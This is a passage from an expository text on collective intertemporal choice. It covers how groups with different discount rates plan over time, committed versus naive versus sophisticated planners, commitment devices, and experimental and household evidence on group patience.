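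Blume and Easley also report an example by Beker and Chattopadhyay (2006) with only money and one risky asset. A patient trader with correct beliefs is driven out, so the link between patience and survival can fail when people can trade only a few assets. Such limited trading may be the more realistic case, since households cannot sell most of their future wages and nobody can trade consumption 200 years from now.

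The pattern can also fail in complete markets if people have recursive preferences instead of discounted utility. Discounted utility uses one number, γ, for both a person's dislike of risk and her dislike of uneven consumption over time. Recursive preferences, often called Epstein–Zin preferences, use a separate number for each. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains Jaroslav Borovička's 2020 result that people with distorted beliefs can survive and even dominate in an economy where people have such preferences.

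Borovička's working paper, *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (2011), studies two agents with different beliefs. For some preferences both survive, and for others each has a positive probability of dominating. Both survive for plausible parameter values when risk aversion exceeds the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption between dates when interest rates change. An agent with wrong beliefs loses on her bets, but she can make up the losses by saving more or by holding more risky assets, which pay a higher average return.

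These exceptions depend on uncertainty. Without it, recursive preferences of this kind rank streams of consumption exactly as discounted utility does, and the drift towards the most patient member returns.

### A trade or an injustice?

Whether the drift is unfair to impatient members depends partly on whether they got something in return. Suppose two partners own equal shares of a business that pays 100 units a year forever. They have logarithmic utility and discount rates of 1% and 3%, and they can trade consumption at any date.

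| Year | Patient partner's consumption | Impatient partner's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 |
| 55 | 50 | 50 |
| 165 | 90 | 10 |
| 200 | 95 | 5 |

The impatient partner consumes more than half of the income for 55 years. At her own discount rate, she values the whole plan in year 0 as much as 58 units every year, compared with the 50 she would get without trading. The patient partner values it as much as 55 units every year. Both gain, and the impatient partner agreed to be poor in year 200 in exchange for consuming more early on.

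This defence does not apply to every group. Constantine shares one stream with Patience and gets nothing in return for his shrinking weight. A planner who sets the weights for a whole country has not made a bargain with anyone, although she could argue that its citizens would have agreed to one.

The defence is also weaker when people lose because of mistaken beliefs. The impatient partner gets what she expected from her trades, whereas the traders who bet on wet and dry years agree to each bet only because they disagree about the odds, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity. A trader who loses everything after centuries of bad bets accepted each one, but she was never as well off as she expected.

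The impatient partner will not be alive in year 165, so the person who lives on 10 units is an heir who never signed the contract and did not share in the early consumption. This problem does not arise in the models because people in them live forever. If each member represents a family, the drift lets ancestors spend what their descendants would have had.

Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning studied planners who care about later generations in *Inequality and Social Discounting* (2007). All the families in their model are equally patient, but they face private shocks to their needs, and the planner must give them a reason to report those shocks truthfully. If she cares about later generations only as much as their ancestors did, the efficient plan makes inequality grow without limit, and almost every family ends up in misery. If she also gives later generations some weight of their own, inequality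 settles at a stable level and families that have become poor tend to recover.

The same idea limits the drift caused by differences in patience. Suppose Constantine and Patience found two families, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 per generation that their descendants inherit. The planner adds up the welfare of every generation in both families, discounting it by a factor of 0.9 per generation. Utility in generation t counts because the people alive then enjoy it, and also because each earlier generation cared about it. With equal starting weights, the weight of Constantine's family falls from 50% to 45% after one generation and 32% after five, but it never falls below 20%.

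The weight stabilises because the planner is more patient than either family. In the long run, each family's share is proportional to 1/(0.9 − δᵢ), which is 2.5 for Constantine's family and 10 for Patience's. If the planner's discount factor were below 0.8, Patience's family would still end up with everything, but more slowly.

To protect the descendants of impatient families, the planner has to overrule their ancestors. Constantine values the next generation's utility at half his own and Patience values it at four fifths of hers, but the planner gives it more weight than either of them does. If the group can save, the planner will therefore make both founders save more than they want to. Everyone in the first generation would prefer another plan, so the planner respects unanimity only if later generations' preferences also count.

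## What happens when the group can revise its plan?

Influence drifts towards the most patient member only in groups that keep to their plans. A planner who gives Constantine and Patience equal weights again every day stops the drift, because she never lets Constantine's weight fall. The household's outcome then depends on whether she foresees her own revisions and whether she can prevent them.

### Three kinds of planner

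In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), Robert Strotz studied a single person whose discounting makes her revise her plans. Robert Pollak developed the analysis in 1968. Economists now distinguish three types of planner. A committed planner makes a plan once and binds herself to it. A naive planner picks the best plan every day and wrongly expects to keep to it. A sophisticated planner knows she will revise her plans, so she chooses the best plan she will actually carry out.

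Suppose the household can have 6.6 units of utility on Monday, 10 on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday. On Monday, the planner adds the two members' discounted values and gets 13.2 for Monday's reward, 13 for Tuesday's and 13.35 for Wednesday's.

- The committed planner binds the household to wait for Wednesday and gets the 15 units.
- The naive planner also decides to wait for Wednesday, but on Tuesday she changes her mind and takes the 10 units.
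- The sophisticated planner foresees that she would take the 10 units on Tuesday, so she takes the 6.6 units on Monday.

Judged by the group's preferences on Monday, a sophisticated planner does better than a naive one, and a planner who can commit does best. The members don't agree with this ranking. Constantine does best under the sophisticated planner, since he values 6.6 units on Monday more than either later reward. Patience does worst under that planner, because she would prefer the 10 units on Tuesday.

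To find what a sophisticated planner does, economists treat the planner at each date as a separate player in a game. Each player controls only the decision at their own date and takes the behaviour of later players as given. A decision rule is an equilibrium if no player would gain by departing from it while the others follow it. Heal and Millner trace this approach to Strotz, to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and to David Laibson (1997), who all applied it to decision-makers in conflict with their own future selves. An equilibrium plan is time-consistent because every later planner is willing to carry it out.

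### Two owners and a hotel

The three planners can differ over an investment as well. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once. In the year of the expansion they earn nothing and pay $1 million each, and in every later year they earn $6 million each. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

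Expanding therefore costs each owner $4 million in the year of the work and brings an extra $3 million in every year after it. Alice values the later gains at $6 million, so she is $2 million better off. Bob values them at only $1.5 million, so he is $2.5 million worse off. If they wait k years before expanding, Alice's gain shrinks by a third each year and Bob's loss by two thirds, so the sum of their discounted earnings is

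13.5 + 2(2/3)ᵏ − 2.5(1/3)ᵏ

where 13.5 is what they get if they never expand.

| Expand after | Alice | Bob | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

A committed planner expands after two years. An appendix to the paper gives the total for this plan as about 14.2, but the formula gives 14.11.

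The paper's agent is a committed planner who follows the strategy that is best at the start. Suppose the planner can instead reconsider every year, and always adds up the owners' discounted earnings with equal weights. In year 2 she faces the same table as in year 0. Expanding at once is worth 13 and waiting two more years is worth 14.11, so she waits. If she is naive, she does the same every year and never expands, although she always intends to. Her delays fit the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition of a dynamic choice problem, a series of choices that serves a person badly even though each choice seems well suited to her concerns.

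Foresight does not help a sophisticated planner. Expanding at once is worth less to her than expanding at any later date or never expanding, so she prefers to wait whatever she expects later planners to do. Every planner after her also prefers to wait, so never expanding is the only equilibrium.

The owners end up with Bob's favourite outcome, even though the planner gives Alice and Bob equal weight. Alice is about $0.89 million worse off than if they had expanded after two years, and Bob is about $0.28 million better off.

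If the planner shifted the weights by Millner and Heal's formula, she would expand even without a binding commitment. By year 2, Alice would have 80% of the weight and Bob 20%. Expanding at once would then be worth 9.2, compared with 9.0 for waiting another year.

The two-year plan also requires the agent to count years, because nothing about the hotel changes while the owners wait. An agent that considers only the current state has to expand at once, never expand, or decide at random. Bahmani and colleagues find that a random rule can beat the other two. If the agent expands with probability 1/4 each year, the expected total is 13.67. (The paper describes 1/4 as the probability of not expanding, but its formula then gives only 13.25.) The random rule needs commitment too, because whenever the draw comes up "expand", an equal-weight planner would rather wait.

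### Sharing a cake

The hotel owners choose only whether to expand, but most groups also decide how much to consume now and how much to leave for later. Suppose Constantine and Patience share a fund of 100 units that earns no interest, and whatever they spend from it benefits both equally. Economists call this a cake-eating problem. Each member's utility in a period is the logarithm of that period's spending, and the planner weights the two members equally.

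In the first period, the combined weight on utility t periods later is 0.5ᵗ + 0.8ᵗ. The weights are 2 for the first period, 1.3 for the second, 0.89 for the third and so on, and they add up to 7. With logarithmic utility, the best plan divides the cake in proportion to these weights, so a committed planner spends 2/7 of the cake (28.6%) in the first period and 1.3/7 (18.6%) in the second.

A naive planner starts the same way, but in the second period she solves the problem again for the remaining cake and eats 2/7 of it, which is 20.4 units instead of 18.6. She does the same in every later period.

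A sophisticated planner expects later planners to spend some fixed share of whatever she leaves. If she spends c out of a cake of size S, Constantine's discounted utility from the future is ln(S − c) plus a constant, and Patience's is 4 ln(S − c) plus a constant. The planner therefore maximises

2 ln c + 5 ln(S − c)

which again gives 2/7 of the cake. The share that later planners spend affects only the constants, so she cannot make up for their overspending by changing her own.

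Pollak showed that naive and sophisticated planners behave identically when utility is logarithmic. With other utility functions they differ, usually only slightly. If relative risk aversion is 2, the naive planner spends 13.5% of the remaining cake each period and the sophisticated one 13.2%. If it is 0.5, the shares are 53.7% and 54.1%. When members strongly dislike uneven consumption, the sophisticated planner saves a little more to protect them against later overspending. When they don't much mind it, she saves a little less because she sees less point in leaving cake to planners who will spend it too fast.

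| Period | Equal weights, committed | Equal weights, naive or sophisticated | Constantine's weight doubled, committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 18.6 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

For the first period's planner, being unable to commit is as bad as losing about 3% of the cake. Compared with the committed plan with equal weights, the plan without commitment is as bad for Patience as losing about 6% of the cake, but as good for Constantine as gaining about 5%, so he would vote against binding the planner to equal weights.

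### A consistent plan that both members would change

A household that spends 2/7 of its remaining cake every period behaves like one person with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 5/7 (about 0.714), so an observer could not tell from its spending that its planner keeps revising her plans.

No member has a discount factor of 5/7, though. Jackson and Yariv prove that when no member shares the group's discount factor, some change to the plan benefits everyone. The last column of the table gives an example, the plan of a committed planner who gives Constantine twice Patience's weight. Compared with the plan without commitment, this planner spends more in the first period, less for several periods after that, and more in the distant future. Constantine values the change as much as a 3% larger cake, and Patience as much as a 2% larger one. Both would agree to the new plan in the first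 period if they could make it binding.

Heal and Millner think this inefficiency is a stronger objection for groups than for individuals. A person playing a game against her future selves cannot bargain with them because they aren't present. The members of a group are all present at the start and could agree on a better plan. If consumption is private, an equal-weight planner who cannot commit also leaves mutually beneficial trades unmade, as happened when the two sisters split every year's income equally. Heal and Millner also ask why a planner should maximise a weighted sum of utilities at all if the result is inefficient, since efficiency is the usual argument for doing so.

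The argument is strong for couples and business partners, who can sign an agreement. It is weaker for a country that plans over generations, because future citizens, like a person's future selves, cannot bargain.

### Dividends for patient and impatient shareholders

A company's board faces a similar problem when it decides how much cash to pay out. Cao, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates*, model a firm whose cash reserve grows on average but fluctuates at random. The firm pays dividends until the reserve reaches zero, at which point it is ruined. Patient shareholders are more willing than impatient ones to leave cash in the firm so that it survives longer and pays more later.

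The planner acts for shareholders whose discount rates follow a known distribution, and she cannot commit to a plan. Cao and colleagues therefore look for an equilibrium rule that depends only on the current reserve. A rule is an equilibrium if the planner can never gain by departing from it for a very short time. The simplest kind of rule is a barrier, where the firm pays out only the reserve above a certain level. When the planner maximizes a simple weighted average of the shareholders' discounted dividends, exactly one barrier is an equilibrium.

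The planner may also want to give extra weight to shareholders who do badly. She can do this by applying a concave function, one that rises ever more slowly, to each shareholder's total discounted dividends and then averaging the results. Impatient shareholders get the extra weight because they discount the same dividends more and so have lower totals. In Cao and colleagues' numerical examples, the barrier rises with the proportion of patient shareholders and falls as the planner's aversion to low totals grows.

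Whether a barrier equilibrium exists depends on the function. An exponential function gives a single barrier equilibrium, under a mild condition on the planner's aversion, while logarithmic and power functions give none. A one-off payment changes what each shareholder expects from the remaining reserve, which changes the weight the planner gives to each discount rate. So even a planner who foresees every revision may find no simple payout level that she would always keep to.

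### Gaining by giving up control

A planner who cannot bind herself may do better by letting someone else decide. Millner and Heal (2015), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, study a group that manages a productive asset, either as a common resource or as a public good. A sophisticated planner who uses the same weights at every date chooses an inefficient plan at every date. Millner and Heal compare her with another planner, private property and voting. A decision-maker can also lose by having more control in models of market power, international cooperation and regulation.

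#### A more patient planner

Millner and Heal show that the planner would do better at every date by handing her decisions to another planner of the same type whose different weights lead to a more patient plan. In the cake example, the best choice is a planner who gives Patience 5/7 of the weight and Constantine 2/7. That planner spends 24.1% of the remaining cake each period instead of 28.6%. By the equal-weight planner's standards, the switch recovers about two thirds of what the household loses by being unable to commit.

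Constantine loses the equivalent of about 10% of the cake from the change. The equal-weight planner would also like to take back control for a single period, spend 28.6%, and then return the cake to her delegate. If she can do that whenever she likes, the delegation achieves nothing.

#### Private property

If consumption is private, the members can divide the cake. Suppose Constantine and Patience each get 50 units and spend them as the twins Ada and Bertha did. He uses up half of what he has left each period, and she uses up a fifth. Both are better off from the start than under a planner who keeps one common cake and gives them equal amounts every period. The gain is worth as much to Constantine as a 22% larger common cake, and as much to Patience as a 10% larger one.

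Economists usually expect property rights to give the best possible outcome. Millner and Heal find that this holds if society's preferences are time-consistent but not if they are time-invariant. Even in the time-invariant case, property rights can improve on the planner's equilibrium at every date. But someone has to protect the property, or an equal-weight planner will later redivide it, as the time-invariant planner did with the twins' money.

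#### Voting

When consumption is public, members cannot each own a part of it, but they can vote each period on how much to spend. In the cake example, this avoids the cycles that arise when they vote on whole plans. With logarithmic utility, each member wants to spend a share of the cake equal to 1 minus her discount factor, whatever later votes decide. Between two amounts on the same side of her favourite, she prefers the closer one, so the median member's choice wins.

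Whether voting gives a better result than an equal-weight planner who can't commit to a plan depends on who the members are. If two members are like Patience and one is like Constantine, the group votes to spend 20% each period. The planner would spend 25%, and the best constant share by her standards is 22.2%, so voting is slightly better. If the members are Rush, Constantine and Patience, Constantine's choice wins and the group spends 50%. The planner would spend 36%, which is much closer to the best constant share of 27%.

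Millner and Heal, in *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts*, compare voting with planning more generally. If the group can commit, efficient planning can always make everyone at least as well off as voting would. If it cannot, voting may be better. They apply the model to a survey of economists' views on the rate of pure impatience that governments should use. Under a wide range of assumptions, most of the group supports voting, and voting gives higher total welfare, even if members can hide their true discount rates. This shows what a group with the economists' opinions would prefer in the model, but it doesn't test how well real voters manage an asset.

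### Commitment devices and what they cost

Groups can also bind themselves to a plan. Heal and Millner suggest that legal institutions can do this for a government by restricting how later officials may revise the plan. Business partners can sign a contract that they can change only if all agree. Alice and Bob could sign one to expand in year 2. When year 2 came, Bob would want to cancel, but Alice would refuse, because expanding immediately would be worth $11 million to her and never expanding only $9 million.

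Bob is reluctant to sign because in year 0 he values the two-year plan at $4.22 million and never expanding at $4.5 million. Alice could pay him $0.5 million when he signs, which would leave him about $0.22 million better off and her about $0.39 million better off than if they never expanded. She could also buy his half of the hotel. Bob values his half at $4.5 million if they never expand, while Alice would value it at $11 million because as sole owner she would expand at once. A sale at any price between those values would end the conflict, if she can raise the money.

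A unanimity rule also protects bad arrangements. If the owners start with an agreement to keep the hotel as it is, Bob can block the expansion forever unless Alice pays him.

#### Locking money away

People can also commit by holding illiquid assets, which they cannot easily turn into cash, such as a house or a pension. In a group, others may undo this commitment. In *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters*, Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv (2015) study voters who each have self-control problems and put savings into illiquid assets. When the voters later want to spend the money, the government runs up debt to let them consume more now. Voters then rearrange their savings, which creates demand for still more debt. The resulting debt is large and distorts the economy, and banning illiquid assets can make people better off.

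Unlike Constantine and Patience, these voters do not have steady preferences of their own. Neither do the people in the model of Lizzeri and Yariv (2017), who can pay for commitment and also choose when to consume. *Collective Self-Control* compares economies in which people make these decisions privately with ones in which a government that answers to voters makes one or both of them. Welfare is highest if the government makes both decisions or neither. If it controls only the timing of consumption, nobody commits, since locking money away achieves little when a later vote decides how much everyone consumes.

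The 2015 working paper *Collective Self Control* adds that the government invests less in commitment if it controls only that investment than if it also controls consumption. Full control can be better or worse than none, depending on how self-control problems vary across the population. A group that wants to help its members keep to their plans therefore needs to know who will make the later spending decisions before it can judge a commitment device.

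#### Losing the chance to respond to news

Binding agreements also prevent sensible revisions. Suppose Alice and Bob sign the contract to expand in year 2, but the expansion might bring in no extra guests, and they will find out just before work starts. If the contract allows no exceptions, they have to expand even when they learn that no extra guests will come, and each loses $4 million that year. The plan is then worth $11.28 million in total at the start instead of $14.11 million. If the chance of no extra guests is above about 22%, they would do better without the contract, even though they would then never expand.

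The group could add a clause that lets it cancel if demand is weak. The planner would then have a reason to call demand weak in year 2 regardless of the figures, because with equal weights she always prefers to wait. The clause helps only if someone else, such as an outside auditor, judges demand.

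## What do experiments and household data show?

The planners in the hotel and cake examples add up the members' discounted utilities. Real people who choose for a group may also care about fairness, and members who decide together can talk, vote or give way to one another. Economists have run experiments on both kinds of decision, and have looked for signs in couples' spending and savings that the partners discount differently.

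### Choosing for other people

Jackson and Yariv wanted to know whether people who choose for a mixed group reverse their choices, as Constantine and Patience's planner does. Paying subjects at different dates would not have worked well. A student who knows she will receive money next month can spend her savings today, so a later payment need not mean later consumption. She may also be present-biased herself, so an inconsistent choice could come from either her own impatience or combining other people's preferences.

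They therefore used coloured tokens in place of periods. A blue token stood for consumption in the first period, a red one for the second and a grey one for the third. Each group member had an assigned discount factor δ and received 1 cent for a blue token, δ cents for a red one and δ² cents for a grey one. The assigned factors kept the members' preferences steady, and because nobody had to wait, the impatience of the person choosing could not affect the results.

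Sixty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices between two options that paid different amounts to three group members. After each choice, the computer paired the subjects at random, assigned each one the role of a group member, and paid her what her partner had chosen for that role. Each choice therefore affected only somebody else's earnings. Subjects earned $39 on average, plus $5 for showing up. The screen showed what each member would receive, so subjects did not have to multiply tokens by discount factors. In extra sessions, subjects saw the tokens and discount factors instead, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions.

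In the first two choices, member 1 had a discount factor of 0.2 and member 2 had 0.9. Member 3 received 80 cents whatever happened.

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 blue tokens (first period) | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 red tokens (second period) | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 red tokens (second period) | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 grey tokens (third period) | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

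A planner who maximises the total takes the 105 tokens in the first choice and the 160 tokens in the second, so she is present-biased. More than a third of the subjects made exactly these two choices. The experiment included similar pairs with different starting amounts for members 1 and 2. In the published paper, Jackson and Yariv report that three quarters of the planners were present-biased and fewer than 2% were consistent. In the 2011 version, one person out of 60 was consistent. The remaining planners either showed the opposite bias, waiting only when the choice was immediate, or fitted no single pattern.

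#### How much planners cared about equality

Jackson and Yariv also estimated what the planners were trying to achieve. They assumed that each planner maximises

a × (sum of payoffs) − (1 − a) × (standard deviation of payoffs)

where the standard deviation measures how unequal the payoffs are and a lies between 0 and 1. A planner with a = 1 is a pure utilitarian. If all subjects have the same a, the value that fits best is 0.75, and it predicts about 72% of their choices, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Giving each subject her own value raises this only to 82%. More than three quarters of the subjects had an a of 0.7 or higher, and between 15% and 25% cared mostly about equality. Roughly a third behaved as pure utilitarians. Whether an option was better for the worst-off member made little difference once the total and the inequality were accounted for.

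A moderate concern for equality does not prevent the reversal. In the second choice in the table, the 160 grey tokens add 20 cents to the total but increase the standard deviation by about 20 cents, so a planner takes them if her a is above about one half. A planner with a lower a takes the 105 tokens both times and looks consistent in this pair. But across all the pairs, the subjects who cared most about equality tended to show mixed inconsistencies.

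Millner and Heal object that the experiment does not test time consistency, because each subject chose once between fixed streams and never revisited the choice. In a test of consistency, a planner would choose between two streams, the group would receive the first period of the one she chose, and she would then choose again between what remains of the two streams. Her choices on a single day show only that she violates stationarity, which a planner with shifting weights also does even though she keeps to her plans.

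### Groups that vote

Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013), in *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, questioned the same people repeatedly to see whether their plans lasted. Sixty subjects from the University of Rennes took part in three sessions, four weeks apart, both on their own and in 12 fixed groups of five. Each subject had to say, for example, what amount at an earlier date would be as good as €100 four weeks later. The groups answered the same questions about €500, to be shared equally. Some questions concerned the same two dates in successive sessions, which directly tested whether decisions lasted.

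Each group first held four straw polls, in which members anonymously stated an amount and saw everyone else's. The members then voted, and the median amount became the group's answer. In each session, the experimenters drew one subject in five at random and paid out one of that person's choices. The French Treasury guaranteed the transfers so that nobody needed to worry about late payments.

Denant-Boemont and colleagues call an answer patient if the earlier amount equals the later one, which means no discounting. They classify a person or group as patient or impatient if at least four of its six answers are of that type.

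| | Patient | Impatient | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 30.4% | 55.4% | 14.2% |
| Groups | 83.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The groups were also more consistent. Subjects deciding alone significantly violated stationarity, time invariance (which the paper calls age independence) and time consistency in at least one test of each, though by less than 5% on average. The groups did not significantly violate any of the three.

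Most of this consistency follows from the groups' patience. Ten of the 12 groups hardly discounted at all, and a group that values €500 in four weeks as much as €500 now has no impatience that could vary with the delay. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about groups that discount the future and have to reconcile different rates.

The voting rule alone does not explain the groups' patience. As individuals, the subjects gave patient answers 42.3% of the time. If randomly formed groups of five had voted according to those preferences, the median answer would have been patient in only about 36% of decisions. If every group had followed its most patient member, the figure would have been about 94%. The actual figure was 80.6%, so the straw polls must have moved many people towards patience. The group's decision was more patient than the member's own answer in 54% of cases and less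 patient in only 8%. Denant-Boemont and colleagues suggest a bandwagon effect, in which people vote for whatever already looks likely to win.

In the published version, *Patience and time consistency in collective decisions*, Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2016) report further evidence that group decision-making caused these results, rather than repeated questions or choosing for others. Students who sign up for three sessions over eight weeks may be better planners than most people, but that would also affect their individual answers, so it cannot easily explain the gap between individuals and groups.

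### Groups that have to agree

In *Collective Intertemporal Decisions and Heterogeneity in Groups*, Glätzle-Rützler, Lergetporer and Sutter (2021) found that impatient members do worse under a unanimity rule than under a vote, even though any member can hold out. They recruited 753 subjects, each of whom made 20 choices between €10.10 immediately and a larger amount in four weeks. On the standard list, the later amount rose by €0.30 with each row. Subjects first filled in the list alone, and most then filled it in again in a group, which had to agree on a single set of 20 choices. Members submitted proposals, discussed them in an anonymous chat and submitted new ones until everyone's matched. No group needed more than five rounds.

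In some groups, members gained different amounts by waiting. A member with a "high" list gained an extra €0.50 per row, and one with a "low" list gained only €0.10. Everyone in the group had to choose the same rows, but each member received the amounts on her own list.

| Who decides the second time | Later payments chosen alone (out of 20) | Later payments chosen the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Each subject alone again, standard list | 15.30 | 15.35 |
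| Three members, all with the standard list | 15.72 | 16.76 |
| Two members with high lists, one with a low list | 14.59 | 16.54 |
| One member with a high list, two with low lists | 13.33 | 16.54 |

The last row is the most surprising. Two of the three members had little to gain from waiting, yet they moved to the level the third preferred, while she hardly changed her choices. When all three members had the standard list, only groups that already contained a very patient person became more patient. Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues conclude that groups use the choices of their most patient member as a rule of thumb.

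In another version, where pairs chatted for three minutes but then chose separately, talking alone did not increase patience overall. In the chat records, members with more to gain from waiting more often urged the others to change their choices, and the others more often agreed.

The results do not show that groups generally copy their most patient member, because copying her and maximising the group's total discounted payments can lead to almost the same choices. On the standard list, subjects deciding alone waited on 15 or 16 of the 20 rows, which is consistent with valuing a euro in four weeks at just under 90 cents. Suppose that every member of a group with one high and two low lists values it at 90 cents. The member with the high list then wants to wait on 18 rows and each of the others on 9, while a planner maximising the group's total waits on 16. The groups waited on 16.54 rows on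 average, which fits either rule. If each member valued a euro in four weeks at only 70 cents, the rules would be easy to tell apart, because the high-list member would wait on 12 rows and the planner on 2.

The negotiation rules may also have favoured patient members. The rounds continued until the members agreed, so nobody could get the immediate payment by refusing to agree. Bob's veto over the hotel was more useful than a refusal in the experiment, because the hotel stayed as he wanted it if the owners failed to agree. An experiment that paid everyone immediately if the members failed to agree might favour impatient members.

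Other experiments mostly find that groups are more patient than individuals. In Shapiro's *Discounting for You, Me and We* (2010), people decided alone, in pairs and in groups of four. Later papers agree that the groups of four were more patient than individuals, but they disagree about the pairs. Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues report that the pairs were no more patient than individuals, while Denant-Boemont and colleagues cite the pairs as an example of patient joint decisions. Denant-Boemont and colleagues also report that Denant-Boemont and Loheac found in 2011 that groups that had to agree unanimously were more patient than groups that decided by majority.

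### Couples in the laboratory

Economists have also studied real couples, who share a past and a future, unlike strangers in a laboratory. Carlsson and colleagues (2012) asked spouses in rural China to choose first alone and then jointly. In Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues' summary, the joint decisions were a compromise between the wife's and the husband's preferences. That looks more like a weighted sum of the spouses' preferences than the behaviour of the student groups, who moved to one member's position.

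Denant-Boemont and colleagues report that in this study and in *Do Couples Discount Future Consequences Less than Individuals?*, by Abdellaoui, l'Haridon and Paraschiv, people were more patient with a partner than alone, but the couples' joint decisions still violated stationarity. A sum of different discount factors would produce such violations, but so would two present-biased spouses with identical preferences.

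### Why a vote need not behave like a sum

The voting groups in Rennes made consistent choices over time, but the subjects at UCLA who chose for others did not. These results are compatible because a median vote and a sum of utilities respond differently to delay.

Suppose Rush, Constantine and Patience answer a question of the Rennes type, and each unit of money gives one unit of utility. They must name the amount that is as good as 100 units one period later. Rush, whose discount factor is 0.2, says 20, Constantine says 50 and Patience says 80. None of them changes the answer when both dates move further away, so the median stays at 50. A planner who adds up their discounted utilities gives a higher answer the further away the dates are.

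| Date of the earlier payment | Rush | Constantine | Patience | Median vote | Planner who adds utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| After 1 period | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 62 |
| After 10 periods | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 |

The planner's answer changes because Rush's and Constantine's stakes shrink faster than Patience's, but the median depends only on the order of the three answers. A discussion can also lead to a consistent decision if everyone adopts one person's answer, as the groups with unequal lists seem to have done.

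These results do not contradict the theorem that a consistent group must copy one member. The median vote copies Constantine, and the questions compared single payments, for which the conflict with unanimity does not arise.

When groups vote on whole streams of consumption, theory predicts cycles. Jackson and Yariv included some choices to test for such cycles and ran extra experiments in which subjects voted on streams. They report the cycles were common and almost exactly as the theory predicts, but omit the figures to save space.

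### What households spend and save

Adams and colleagues tested the theory on real households' spending. According to Millner and Heal, they strongly rejected a model in which the household maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with constant weights and a shared discount factor. They found considerable support for a model in which the partners have different discount factors and the household carries out an efficient plan. They took this to mean that differences in patience make households inconsistent over time.

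Millner and Heal agree with the findings but dispute this interpretation. The rejected model requires more than time consistency, and in the model that fits the data, the weights follow Millner and Heal's formula, so such a household keeps to its plans. They see the results as support for their view that people who stay together, such as couples, do not return to the same weights every year.

Such a test can be misleading, as the cake example from the previous section shows. The household that reopens its plan every period passes, because it spends like one person with a discount factor of 5/7. The household with a committed planner never revises its plan, but it fails. Its spending falls by 35% after the first period and by about 32% after the second, whereas a single discount factor with logarithmic utility would make the two falls equal.

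However, a good fit does not prove that the couples in the data behave as the model assumes. A model with two discount factors can fit more patterns of spending than a model with one, so it will always fit at least as well. A couple's spending may be consistent with an efficient plan even if they never made one.

*Do Opposites Detract?* (Schaner, 2015) examines the savings of married couples in Kenya. Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues report its finding that couples with poorly matched discount factors made more inefficient savings decisions. For instance, a patient wife might keep money in her own account, even though a joint account pays more interest, because her husband would soon spend it from the joint account. Whether or not the couple's plan is consistent, it is inefficient, since both partners could gain by using the better account and agreeing on how to divide the money. The finding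 is therefore evidence against assuming that all couples reach efficient decisions by bargaining.

### Telling disagreement from members' own present bias

A couple may drop its savings plan because the partners differ in patience, even if each has consistent preferences over time, or because at least one of them is present-biased. Researchers often can't tell which from the couple's joint decisions alone. In the UCLA experiment, every member had consistent preferences, so only disagreement could make the group present-biased. This is the clearest evidence that combining different discount factors is enough to produce present bias.

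In the Rennes experiment, groups could have been inconsistent because of their members' own present bias or because the members disagreed, and Denant-Boemont and colleagues' attempt to separate the two causes is not convincing. They simulated a benevolent planner who combined the members' individual answers, and found that she violated all three consistency conditions. They say that this replicates the UCLA result. But if the planner adds up the amounts that the members named, as the description suggests, she can be inconsistent only if the members are. Rush, Constantine and Patience name 20, 50 and 80 at every delay, so the sum is always 150. The simulated planner's violations were also about the same size as the individuals' own. The simulation therefore seems to reflect the subjects' present bias and is weak evidence about the effect of disagreement.

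Group members show more present bias in some decisions than in others. Experimenters have found little of it when people choose between dated payments, and considerably more when they divide tedious work between now and later. Jackson and Yariv similarly note that many people look consistent in simple laboratory choices, while models of inconsistent people fit saving and physical exercise well. Groups that divide chores or plan their retirement may therefore have more trouble with their members' own present bias than groups of students who choose between two payments.

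The distinction between individual and group present bias may not be sharp. A policy brief from the International Growth Centre (IGC, 2024) cites models that treat one person as several decision-makers. Thaler and Shefrin (1981), for example, describe each person as a farsighted "planner" and a shortsighted "doer". If people are like this, even one person's present bias comes from combining motives that discount the future at different rates.

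## Can a single group discount rate be defended by weakening unanimity?

A planner who applies one constant discount factor at every date never reverses her plans. But Jackson and Yariv proved that if she also endorses every plan that all members prefer, she must adopt one member's preferences. Some economists keep the constant factor but let the planner ignore some unanimous preferences. They disagree about which ones, so for Constantine and Patience, whose factors are 0.5 and 0.8, the proposed group factors range from 0.5 to almost 1.

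### Counting people who are not yet born

Dams and climate policies affect people who cannot yet express a preference. *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) models a society in which each person lives for one period and cares about her own consumption and that of later generations. Each child inherits her parent's discount factor and tastes. The paper replaces the usual unanimity condition with *intergenerational Pareto*, under which the planner must endorse a plan if everyone alive and everyone yet to be born prefers it, but need not endorse one that only the living prefer.

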